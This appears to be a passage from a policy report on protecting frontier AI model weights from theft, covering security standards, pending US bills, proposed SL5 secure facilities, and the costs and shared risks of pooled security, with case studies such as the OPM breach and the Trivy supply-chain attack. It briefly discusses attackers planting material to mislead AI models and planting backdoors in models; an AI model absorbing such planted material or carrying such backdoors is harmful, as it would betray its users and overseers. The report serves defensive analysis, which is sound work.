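The statutory regulator would sort developers into tiers partly by how much computation they use in training. A lab knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it could prepare the right defences in advance. Arnold's tiers, which depend on what the model can do, would make that harder. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a capable model with less computation.

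How well each design works depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. In the earlier invented example, a lab declined a $100 million security measure that was worth $60 million a year to it. The expected penalty would have to exceed the $40 million difference to change that decision. If inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap each year, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. If the lab assessed itself and the government had a 5 per cent chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $800 million, compared with the $13 million ILC settlement.

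Under authorisation for federal use, a lab that falls short of the standard loses government business instead of paying the fine. A contract would have to earn the lab more than $40 million a year in profit to justify the same measure. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four labs were worth up to $200 million each in total, so few of them would earn that much on their own. Government business can also end for other reasons. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were still disputing limits on the military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had left the company out of its agreements that May. Relying only on Pentagon contracts might therefore miss one of the labs with the most to protect.

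Industry certification has the weakest penalty, since losing a certificate hurts a company only if others refuse to deal with uncertified companies. The payment-card rules have force because shops need to accept cards. Cloud providers could play a similar role for labs by refusing to host uncertified developers. But some cloud providers compete with the labs and would be judging their rivals.

### What applies to labs now

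CMMC would not cover a lab's commercial weights even if all four phases were in force, because the definition of CUI excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from the government or from work done for it. Labs therefore choose their own standards. Mitch and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cite a mix of standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls, an audit scheme from the accounting profession and RAND's security levels. A customer cannot easily compare these standards.

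The proposal closest to a common standard for preventing weight theft is the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in June 2025. It would require the NSA's AI Security Center to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign states, covering weak points at developers and data centres, the items most valuable to a thief, and ways to detect and stop an attack. Following the playbook would be voluntary. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as a separate law, but the intelligence provisions attached to the defence authorisation act for 2026 seem to contain a similar instruction for the NSA to write guidance.

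That act, which became law in December 2025, also requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework is to cover weights, source code and training methods, and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. It would apply only to companies that do AI work for the Pentagon. Because CMMC's outside assessments are suspended, it is unclear how the Pentagon would check that these companies comply.

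*Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a newer bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, that would add reporting requirements. It would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that did. Covered suppliers would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and would recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute national security risk.

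The bill would give the Pentagon information it now lacks, but it sets no minimum level of security, so a lab could truthfully report weak defences and still comply.

Other bills address related problems. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes voluntary standards against distillation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers a proposal for the NSA to examine powerful models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

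These bills are all still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless lawmakers attach them to a larger measure such as the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some members want to use that bill to tighten controls on chip exports. They also report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are eager to investigate technology companies but have not settled on the form of their AI policy.

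### Why an audit may reach SL3 but not SL5

CMMC's three levels do not correspond to RAND's security levels. The criminals and insiders that SL3 should withstand mostly rely on stolen passwords, unpatched software and accounts that can open too many files. The defences are well known, and an assessor can check each one. CMMC Level 2's 110 requirements would need additions to protect weights, such as a limit on copies, a cap on outgoing data and a second person's approval before anyone reads the weights. An assessor could check these too, so a lab that met the expanded standard all year might well reach SL3.

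Keeping to the standard all year is harder than meeting it at an assessment. If assessments happen every three years, a lab whose controls slipped a month after one could keep its certificate for almost three more years, subject only to its own yearly confirmation that it still complies. Alerts from a shared monitoring centre could reveal the lapse sooner.

SL5 is different because the attacker can study the standard and look for attacks it doesn't cover, such as tampering with equipment before delivery. Mitch and colleagues found that some important security controls have no explicit standard yet, so an assessor has nothing to measure them against. Some of the hardware SL5 needs does not exist. In 2023, CISA's red team attacked a large federal agency that had to follow federal security rules, and the agency's defenders noticed nothing for about five months.

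A regulator could instead specify a result, as the chemical-plant standards did. For example, it could require the lab to detect a tester who starts with an engineer's account before the tester takes more than 1 per cent of the weights file. With the cap described earlier, the lab would have about a day to do so. But a pass would show only that the lab can stop attackers as skilled as the testers. The few people who can imitate a top-priority state operation mostly work for intelligence agencies, so a private audit firm could not credibly certify a lab at SL5.

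## Shared and government-built secure facilities

A lab can delete old accounts or install a patch within days of an auditor telling it to, but SL5 requires shielded buildings and chips with new security features, which take years to plan and build. Several proposals would therefore have the government, alone or with the labs, build a few secure sites and bring the weights to them.

### Defences that belong to the building

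The most detailed design is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier labs. The first version focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead.

The draft puts every computer with a network path to protected weights in a "Red Zone" built to SCIF construction rules. People enter through a mantrap, a small room with interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person in. Two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

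Computers also leak information through their radio emissions, sound and power use, which vary with the calculations they perform. A spy with the right equipment may be able to read these signals from outside. The draft calls for shielding around the Red Zone, separately conditioned power, and a second shield around each rack of weight servers. The second shield would cut the signals' power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

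Weights can stay encrypted on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An SL5 chip would hold its own keys, run only code with an approved digital signature, stop the server around it from reading its memory, and resist attempts to open it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and vendors generally do not claim that commercial chip security stops physical attacks.

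Somebody could also tamper with the equipment before delivery. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. Whoever controls the chip has privileged access to the server, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the world's supply. To reduce such risks, the SL5 draft proposes inspections, X-rays of critical parts and, where possible, several suppliers.

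The weights are stored in a "weight enclave", a group of machines inside the Red Zone with its own boundary. The site's network is not connected to outside networks, and hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave, even to the rest of the site. The limit still works if a thief has beaten every other defence. Anything too large for it, such as a full copy of the weights, must be moved on an encrypted drive.

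### Why existing data centres are hard to convert

A shield works only if it has no gaps, so every pipe, duct and cable through a wall needs special treatment. To shield a working data hall, the owner would have to switch off the servers, rebuild the walls, floor and ceiling, and probably reroute the cooling. Other customers may rent space in the same building. Security features in new chips are a separate problem, because the manufacturer has to design them in before production starts.

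Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, the consultancy Arnold relied on for claims about Chinese access to the labs. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers in November 2024. One AI security expert told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. The Harrises think some states may be able to extract weights directly from leaked signals, but the more common view is that such signals carry too little data for that and mainly threaten encryption keys.

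Their evidence is hard to weigh because most of their witnesses are anonymous and they blacked out many technical details, including their reasons for fearing direct extraction. They also want a large government programme. The task force worked with named security chiefs from the industry and reached a similar view of the timing, so the general claim about long lead times is more credible than the alarming details.

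Some weaknesses can be fixed without a new building. A former special forces soldier told Harris and Harris that he could destroy a key component of a roughly $2 billion data centre for under $20,000, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. One of the former soldiers they spoke to said simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

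Lower security targets may also suit existing buildings better. A lab could meet much of SL3 with access controls and monitoring while it waited for a shielded site. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop on data-centre security lists a RAND talk on SL3 and the task force's talk on SL5 (NIST, 2026).

### A prototype, a refuge and a full-scale site

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the government start with a feasibility study. CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would check whether any government or commercial sites are worth converting, draw up construction requirements, and determine who has the legal authority to run such a facility. Nevo treats conversion as an open question, whereas the experts Harris and Harris interviewed had largely ruled it out.

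The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then fund small prototypes that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch, which takes far more chips. Engineers would use the prototypes to test individual defences, train staff and fix design mistakes, while government customers ran sensitive work on them. Harris and Harris suggest starting even smaller, with a single chip or a group of eight, which attackers could test before anyone paid for a larger version.

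If the prototypes worked, the government would build full-scale SL5 sites with the labs, chip makers, cloud providers and construction firms. The government would own the sites, and partners would help operate them. IFP puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be about 60 times what the government spent on industrial security in the 2025 fiscal year. Some of that money would buy chips and power equipment that the labs need anyway, so the extra cost of security is smaller than the total. The essay does not give a separate figure for it.

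The prototypes would also give labs an emergency place to move a model found to be dangerous after training. Suppose tests show that a new model can find and exploit software flaws far better than its makers expected, and its weights are stored in an ordinary data centre. The lab could carry the weights to a prototype on an encrypted drive, delete every other copy, and let a few approved users run the model there.

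An emergency refuge for model weights is probably the most useful part of the plan, because a small site could provide one years before the full-scale sites opened. But a spy who copied the weights before the move would still have them. The lab would also have to find and delete the versions it saved during training, since the last few may be nearly as capable as the final model. The refuge would need compatible chips and tested software before an emergency, which labs could check by moving a harmless model there once a year and timing the transfer.

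The task force similarly wants labs to be able to switch their own sites to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. That is quick for such a large change, but a theft could happen sooner, so a lab would still need somewhere to put a dangerous model in the meantime.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

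IFP models the full-scale sites on the national laboratories. The Energy Department owns the land, buildings and equipment of 17 laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The contractors, often universities or groups of companies, hire the scientists and manage the work. The department pays their costs plus a fee and can replace a contractor that performs badly. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army.

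A government-owned site would have some advantages over a private one. According to the SL5 draft, only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest NSA-certified network encryption devices and some trusted chip suppliers. The draft also lets a company's own security chief approve its building, and the task force is unsure whether such self-certification provides real assurance. Government inspectors would have less reason to overlook a fault, although an agency that both owns and inspects a site has its own reputation to protect.

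The laboratories' security record is mixed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb despite the guards and censors. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, another Los Alamos scientist, moved secret weapons files from the classified network to an unclassified one and then onto portable tapes. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secrets. The government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for how it had held him before trial.

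Congress responded to the security scandals of that period by creating a separate agency for the weapons laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which began operating in 2000. But in 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences of Y-12, a contractor-run uranium plant in Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building where weapons-grade uranium was stored.

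These cases show that guards and clearances are not enough. They do not show that contractor-run sites are worse than private ones, because they come from decades of work by tens of thousands of people, and successes stay secret. Lee's method is the closest to a theft of weights, and an SL5 enclave defends against it directly by having no network path to the outside, requiring a second person's approval, and preventing unapproved copying programs from running.

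AI companies and national laboratories already work together, as OpenAI does with Los Alamos. Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. These partnerships mostly bring a copy of the model to the government's data and computers, so they do little to protect the original weights the company holds.

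CSIS also points out a danger in storing AI companies' weights near nuclear research. Weapons systems run on closed networks, but the research environments around them are less isolated. If a foreign service broke into one of those environments to steal a commercial model, American officials might mistake the theft for nuclear espionage and respond much more harshly. This could deter some thieves, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into a crisis. A new site far from the weapons laboratories would avoid most of the confusion.

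### The Army's ready-made environment for small suppliers

The Army's Next-Gen Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE) programme shares security on a much smaller scale. A small defence supplier works inside a secure computing environment that someone else builds and maintains, so it does not have to meet each of CMMC's technical requirements on its own.

The Army announced its pilot of a secure cloud environment for small businesses in October 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the Army's cyber staff were to run the environment outside the Army's own network, so that companies could use their usual software. The undersecretary of the Army told a conference that it would meet all of the CMMC requirements. The U.S. Army's *Army to pilot secure, cloud environment for small businesses* says only that it would meet "a majority of the CMMC controls", which is more plausible,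 because a company still has to train its own staff and secure its own buildings.

The Army planned to spend about $26 million on the pilot in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces effort to help small business meet cybersecurity requirements*. By May 2026 the design had become a marketplace of private providers. ExecutiveBiz's *Army Awards 8 Spots on NCODE Cybersecurity Support Contract* reports that the Army chose eight providers to compete for up to $49 million of work over five years, and that the pilot can take up to 1,000 businesses. If 1,000 businesses used the full $49 million, that would be about $9,800 a year for each.

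Summit 7's *What is NCODE?*, a customer page from one of the eight providers, estimates that NCODE saves a company with two to ten employees about $100,000, though the company still pays for its own outside assessment. The saving is about a sixth of the total cost that the federal small-business agency, SBA (2026), estimates for such companies, although the smallest firms may pay less. NCODE would therefore help a good deal, but compliance would still be expensive.

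Uptake is harder to judge. There is capacity for 1,000 businesses, but neither the Army nor its providers seem to have published how many have enrolled. Summit 7 says it is preparing for up to 150,000 users in the full programme's first year. At ten employees or fewer per company, that would mean at least 15,000 companies, and the $49 million would give each no more than about $3,300 over five years. The Pentagon also removed one of the main reasons to join when it suspended outside CMMC assessments in July 2026.

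NCODE protects ordinary documents and email, so it would not protect a frontier lab's weight servers. A similar service could suit the labs' smaller suppliers, whose systems have already given hackers a way to reach lab data.

### What a lab could do inside

The SL5 draft allows a lab to train, adjust, run and study its models inside an enclave. The work would feel very different from ordinary AI research:

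| Ordinary practice | At an SL5 site | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write and change code on the machines that hold the model | Every program needs testing and a digital signature before it enters the enclave | Researchers can experiment more freely on less sensitive models elsewhere on the site |
| Staff work from home | Staff work in a Red Zone without phones, cameras or video calls, and normally without windows | The lab can build a Red Zone in a city office and connect it by encrypted links |
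| Staff download code and data from the internet | Outside material waits in a separate area for screening | Software does the first check, and people review what it flags |
| The lab installs new chips as soon as they arrive | The lab tests a sample for tampering and accepts only chips with the right security features | The lab can agree the features with the manufacturer during design |
| Customers use the model over the internet | The network has no public connection | The lab can sell less dangerous models from ordinary data centres |

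The delay for researchers depends mostly on how often they need the real weights. In a hypothetical project of 20 one-day attempts, a day of approval for each attempt would lengthen the project from four working weeks to eight. If the researcher could make 15 of those attempts on a smaller model outside the enclave, approval would delay only the other five, and the project would take five weeks.

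Supervising repairs would take few staff. If a site had 100,000 chips and 5 per cent failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. If each replacement took an hour and required two vetted escorts, the escorts would work a combined 28 hours a day, or the time of about four people. Redesigning a whole cluster would take much longer, because the lab would have to test the new hardware and approve software for it.

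The task force thinks the restrictions will matter less as AI does more of the research. Its main example is a lab whose models design and run most experiments, and whose profit comes increasingly from that internal work. The models would run their experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves but on the closed network. They would still need data from outside, and the task force admits that nobody can reliably detect material that a skilled attacker has planted to mislead a model.

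### Rivals in one building

Six labs on one campus could share the guards, shielding, inspectors and secure loading docks that each would need separately in its own building. Each lab would still need its own enclave, encryption keys and vetted staff. NCODE providers make a similar choice on a smaller scale. Some put all their customers in one environment, while Summit 7 gives each company a separate environment but uses the same support and monitoring for all of them.

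Competing labs that share a facility may need more than separate rooms. Power use can reveal a model's structure, as in the attack that Gladstone AI described, so a lab that shared an electrical supply with a rival might learn something about the rival's model. The SL5 draft does not settle whether enclaves need their own racks, rooms or buildings, or how to isolate shared power and cooling. The safest arrangement for competitors is probably separate buildings inside one guarded fence, each with its own power equipment.

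The site's operator would see deliveries, maintenance requests and total power use, which reveal when a lab is starting a large training run. The operator should therefore be as independent of the AI business as the operator of a shared monitoring centre. It would also need rules for dividing scarce chips and power, agreed before any lab moved in. Dividing them would be harder if the site also served as an emergency refuge, because a dangerous model from one lab might displace another lab's work.

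Putting several labs in one place also creates a more valuable target. An attack like the one the former soldier described could stop all of them for months, so the labs would need at least two campuses. The plan would also not work for a lab that trains one model across several distant sites, because under the draft, weight enclaves at different sites cannot connect to each other over a network, and large transfers between them must go by physical drive. The task force suggests that daily deliveries might be enough for some kinds of training, but calls this speculative.

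### Millions of users from a few sites

Power is a bigger obstacle than distance to running AI models from a few sites. Text is small, and a person can wait a fraction of a second for an answer from another continent, but the sites would need enormous amounts of power. Harris and Harris think gas turbines could supply three to five gigawatts at one place if the government waived environmental rules, although Energy Department staff told them in December 2024 that more than one gigawatt was impossible within a couple of years.

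The harder conflict is between serving many customers and capping outgoing data. If each person receives about 2,000 tokens of text a day, or roughly 8 kilobytes, an enclave capped at one megabit per second can send out 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for about 1.35 million people. Serving 100 million people would take 800 gigabytes a day, which requires a cap of at least 74 megabits per second. At that speed, someone could copy out a one-terabyte weights file in about 30 hours. Images and video would make the problem much worse.

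A thief who used the whole connection would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. If stolen data disguised as normal answers made up a tenth of the traffic, the theft would take about 12 days. The lab could gain more time by removing the model's private reasoning from its answers before sending them, as the SL5 draft suggests. It could also spread customers over ten sites with a lower cap at each, but a thief who got into all ten could take a different part of the file from each and finish just as quickly.

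Serving the public from the site would also require an internet connection, which the SL5 draft forbids. Even a narrow, text-only link would let anyone send questions to a machine that holds the weights. A lab could keep its most dangerous model on the closed network and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres, but it would give up revenue from its best product while competitors sold theirs. Larger models would ease the conflict somewhat, because a file ten times the size takes ten times as long to copy out over the same connection.

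## What pooling saves and what it puts at risk

Labs on one campus would split the cost of a fence, and members of a shared monitoring centre split the cost of staffing it overnight. Each lab still pays for the rest of its security, so the saving depends on how much of the total cost the labs can share. Sharing also makes several labs depend on one supplier, whose failure can hurt all of them at once.

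### The cost-sharing formula

Let F be the yearly cost of the security work that labs can share, and v the cost that each weight holder must bear itself. A lab alone pays F + v. In a pool of N labs that split the shared work equally, each lab pays

F/N + v.

Suppose eight labs each need security that costs 400 units a year, and F is the part of that cost they can split equally by pooling. If F is 100, pooling cuts each lab's bill from 400 to 312.5, a saving of about 22 per cent. If F is 300, the bill falls to 137.5, a saving of about 66 per cent.

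The first few members bring most of the saving. With F at 300, a pool of four already saves each lab 56 per cent, and no pool could save more than 75 per cent. The formula assumes that the shared work costs the same however many labs join. A real centre needs more analysts and storage as it grows, and competing labs would have to pay for barriers to keep their data apart. If each member added 20 units to the centre's costs, the eight labs would save 61 per cent instead of 66.

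### Which costs labs can split

Published figures from other sectors give a rough idea of which costs belong to F and which to v. The figure for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, combines its federal appropriation from Washington Technology's *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (2026) with its membership from Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The vetting figure comes from an older GAO audit.

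| Cost | Kind | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Mostly F | $689,280 for a university alone, or $81,000 to $98,000 as a member of OmniSOC |
| Warnings and sensors for local governments | Mostly F | $27 million of federal money in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $1,450 for each of 18,574 members |
| Staff vetting | Mostly v, because each extra person needs another check | Over $1 billion for more than 2 million federal investigations in the 2011 fiscal year, or about $500 each |
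| Outside audit | v | About $102,000 for a small defence supplier |
| Meeting the audited standard | Mostly v | About $389,000 for a small defence supplier that assesses itself. The Army's shared environment saves the smallest firms about $100,000 |
| Shielded buildings | F for fences and guards, v for each lab's enclave | Tens of billions of dollars for IFP's full-scale sites, with no separate figure for security |
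| Access control, patching and limits on outgoing data at a lab | v | None in these sources |

The $500 average covers both quick checks and long Top Secret investigations, so a thorough investigation of a lab engineer would cost more. None of the figures comes from an AI lab, and the table leaves out the largest drawback Rosen described, which is slower research.

A large lab's saving is probably closer to 22 per cent than to 66 per cent. Monitoring is easy to share, but a large lab would keep its own security team anyway, and the measures that distinguish SL4 from ordinary good security mostly belong to v. A smaller developer that would otherwise have to hire its first night shift has much more to gain.

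### Eight labs behind one service

The danger of a common failure is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that eight labs, each defending itself, each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights to a thief over some period. The chance that at least one lab is robbed is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 per cent.

The chance that thieves rob all eight is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that a shared service cuts each lab's own risk to 4 per cent, but that there is a 5 per cent chance of thieves breaking into the service and using it to take every lab's weights. The chance that at least one lab is robbed falls to

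1 − 0.95 × 0.96⁸ ≈ 31 per cent,

while the chance that all eight are robbed rises to about 5 per cent. Each lab also gains less than the drop from 10 to 4 per cent suggests. Once the shared risk is included, a lab's total risk is 8.8 per cent. If the chance of a breach at the service were above 6.25 per cent, every lab would be safer alone.

This example assumes that the service has administrator accounts at every lab. A thief who broke into a service that held only copied logs would still have to get into each lab. Suppose that the logs helped the thief enough to raise each lab's risk from 4 to 20 per cent:

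| Arrangement | Risk to each lab | Chance that at least one is robbed | Chance that all eight are robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab alone | 10% | 57% | 1 in 100 million |
| Shared service that controls members' machines | 8.8% | 31% | About 5% |
| Shared service that holds only copied logs | 4.8% | 31% | About 1 in 8 million |

The figure of one in 8 million is too low because it treats the eight break-ins as independent. A thief who used the same stolen records against eight labs would tend to succeed or fail at several together. The real figure should still be far below 5 per cent.

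A service that can only warn its members may also protect them less well. If it cut each lab's own risk only to 6 per cent, each lab's total risk would be 6.7 per cent, still below 8.8 per cent. But the chance that at least one lab is robbed would rise to 41 per cent.

The choice therefore depends partly on which outcome does the most harm. A foreign state that wants a frontier model for its own use may need to steal from only one lab, so the chance of a single theft matters most. If it wants to plant backdoors in the models that a rival country depends on, an attack that reaches all eight labs at once is much worse. A lab can get much of the benefit of both designs by paying its own staff to be on call and act on the service's alarms. That raises v, but gives no outsider control of the weight servers.

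### The theft of federal personnel files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, once ran a pooled vetting service. In 1995 it did about 30 per cent of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Privatizing OPM Investigations* (1995). In 2015 its inspector general put its share at more than 95 per cent, for over 100 agencies, in *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (McFarland 2015).

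In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team warned OPM that a third party had seen hackers taking data from its network. OPM watched the intruder until late May, then forced it out because it was getting close to the vetting files. But a different hacker had entered on 7 May with a contractor's stolen login details. SecurityWeek reports that this intruder stayed for nearly a year, copying background investigations in July and August, personnel records in December and fingerprints in early 2015.

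The vetting files covered 21.5 million people and, according to CNNMoney (2015), 5.6 million people's fingerprints were exposed. The personnel records of an overlapping group of 4.2 million were in a data centre that the Interior Department ran as a shared service.

The breach also harmed people who weren't in the files. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* cites unnamed officials who said that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the American embassy as a precaution. The stolen files included State Department staff, so the Chinese government could compare them with a list of people at the embassy to find anyone missing from the files, who might be a CIA officer. A shared vetting database for AI labs would be similarly useful to a spy, because it would show who was approved to work with the weights at every lab.

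The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that OPM could have prevented the theft and that its leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from the inspector general. The Republican majority's staff wrote the report about a Democratic administration, but the inspector general's warnings came from inside the agency. According to SecurityWeek, basic controls such as two-factor login might have stopped the intruder.

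A better-run service might therefore have kept its files safe. But if the agencies had still done their own vetting, an agency with equally poor security would have lost only its own staff's records. The clean-up was also expensive. The government hired a company for $20 million to protect the first 4.2 million victims from identity theft, then set up a contract that all agencies could use for such services, with an estimated value of $500 million over five years. That $500 million is about half of what OPM received for investigations in 2011.

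OPM's service also failed its customers in ways that involved no theft. Between 2008 and 2012 its largest contractor, USIS, submitted many investigations without the quality reviews that its contract required. USIS had also done the final review in 103,369 of these cases. OPM later checked 1,100 of them and judged that only 3.2 per cent lacked necessary information. McFarland's staff rechecked 120 of the 1,100 and rejected 21 that OPM had accepted. Agencies that used the service could not easily have known which of their employees had been poorly investigated.

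OPM dropped USIS in 2014, and the loss of capacity affected every customer. A former OPM official told Federal News Network that the agency came within six weeks of being unable to pay its own investigators. According to GAO, the backlog grew from 190,000 cases in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017. Congress moved to let the Pentagon do its own investigations. If labs sent all their vetting to one provider, a similar failure could stop them all from hiring for sensitive jobs at once.

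### A security scanner that spread an attack

Companies that use the same software can share a weakness even if they never agree to pool their security. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for known flaws. The European Commission received the altered version through its normal updates. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, concluded that the attackers had used it to steal a secret key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account.

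They used the key to steal data from a web hosting service that the Commission shared with other EU bodies. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* reports that the stolen data related to the websites of up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them outside the Commission. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those possibly affected.

A hacking group published about 340 gigabytes of the data. According to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026), it contained mostly names, usernames and email addresses, along with nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email, most of them automated notices. The harm was limited only because the hosting service held little that was secret. One stolen key had exposed dozens of organisations that had no part in choosing the scanner.

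The same campaign reached the AI industry within days. According to the SANS Institute, on 24 March the attackers used login details stolen through Trivy to alter LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and many other model providers. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* links the campaign to the theft at Mercor, which supplied Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Halborn's *Explained* (2026). Three competing labs thus shared a supplier that used a program compromised through a third company's security tool.

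The figure of one in 100 million in the example above assumes that labs defending themselves alone fail independently, but labs that buy from the same suppliers already face some risk of a common failure. A pooled service should be compared with that existing risk. A pool could even reduce it if one team tested updates to widely used tools before members installed them. The testing would have to be quick, because the Danish energy companies suffered from installing a patch too late.

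Tools that run on a member's machines need tight limits on what they can reach. A scanner should run where no cloud keys are stored, or with a temporary key that can only read the code it is checking. Companies that manage other companies' computers need the same limits on their access. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two alleged members of APT10, a Chinese hacking group, with breaking into such companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that the group stole administrators' login details and used them to enter clients' networks. The victims' computers were in at least 12 countries.

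Good Morning America's *US indicts alleged Chinese hackers for 'unrelenting effort' to steal tech* reports that the FBI's director compared this to getting the keys from a building's maintenance supervisor. The indictment also alleges that the hackers moved one client's data through other clients' networks before sending it out. If a shared service connected labs' networks, a thief could send one lab's weights out through the lab with the loosest limit on outgoing data. The allegations are unproven, but the access that such companies have would readily allow this method.

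### Free riding

The formula F/N + v applies only if every lab pays a share. Suppose a warning service costs 300 units a year and is worth 60 to each of eight labs. The total benefit is 480 and an equal share is 37.5, so the service is worth running. But if labs get the warnings whether or not they pay, each does better to let the other seven pay. The service needs at least five paying members, because if four labs stop paying, the remaining four must each pay 75 for something worth 60, and they will leave too.

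Free riding is less of a problem for shared monitoring than for shared warnings, because a monitoring centre can stop watching the network of a lab that does not pay. Warnings are harder to withhold, and withholding them would often be a mistake, since the theft of weights from a lab that had left the pool would still harm everyone else. Fees are therefore a suitable way to fund monitoring, while government money or a compulsory levy is better for warnings.

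Vetting is the simplest service to charge for. OPM billed its customer agencies for the work it did, according to an audit by the OPM Office of the Inspector General, so each agency paid roughly in proportion to the number of people it sent to be vetted. This kept costs fair but did not protect customers when the provider failed.

Equal shares would also push out the members with the least money, as happened when smaller utilities stayed out of CRISP. Fees in proportion to revenue would keep small developers in the pool, but the largest labs would then subsidise their competitors. They might accept this if a small developer held a dangerous model, or if hackers targeting the largest labs were likely to try their tools on the small developer first.

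### How the Multi-State ISAC lost its federal money

A public subsidy solves the free-rider problem until the government withdraws it. The Multi-State ISAC had received federal money since 2005 and gave its members free services, including a security operations centre, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began cutting this funding. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the ISAC, kept the services going with its own money from 6 March, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025). It spent roughly $1 million a month on subsidies that year. The federal contribution ended on 30 September, and the ISAC began to charge fees.

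On that day it had 18,574 members, including every state and territory. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70 per cent. Some members left because they had no money. Washington State withdrew because of a budget deficit, which also removed nearly 500 local bodies. The department had also barred states and localities from using federal grants to pay the fees, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases in support of a bill to restore the funding.

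Other members doubted the value. Kentucky reviewed its programmes and found that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". The ISAC's results are hard to check from outside. Daily Security Review's *DHS Cuts $27M Cybersecurity Support* repeats the ISAC's figure of more than 43,000 potential attacks detected in 2024, but a state cannot tell from that how many would have done damage.

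In response, some states formed smaller pools inside the larger one. Eleven had agreed to buy membership for all their local governments by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and 15 had done so by June. These agreements had brought in 2,895 local organisations. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC, says in *Standing Strong Together* that statewide memberships make more than 25,000 eligible. The two counts may come from different months, but they suggest that many local bodies did not join even when their state paid. The ISAC also gave free or cheaper membership to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members.

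The shared data seems to have declined much less than the membership. In June the ISAC still received records from about 400,000 computers and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, published by the ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security, describes the effect on its threat intelligence as "minimal overall". The operator has a financial interest in saying so because it charges membership fees, but the claim is plausible if most of those who left had contributed little data. Some of the records may also have come from the thousands of localities that had neither cancelled nor started paying, which the operator had only begun to remove. The members who left lost the most, since they no longer receive the warnings.

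On 8 June, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the money. The *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would provide $50 million a year from the 2027 fiscal year, nearly twice the old appropriation. The funding would not need a new vote each year, which would make another sudden cut harder, although a later Congress could repeal the law. The bill went to committee. In September, the ISAC's operator announced a pilot in which OpenAI's technology will help local governments find and rank their security weaknesses (Center for Internet Security, 2026).

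### Staff losses at CISA

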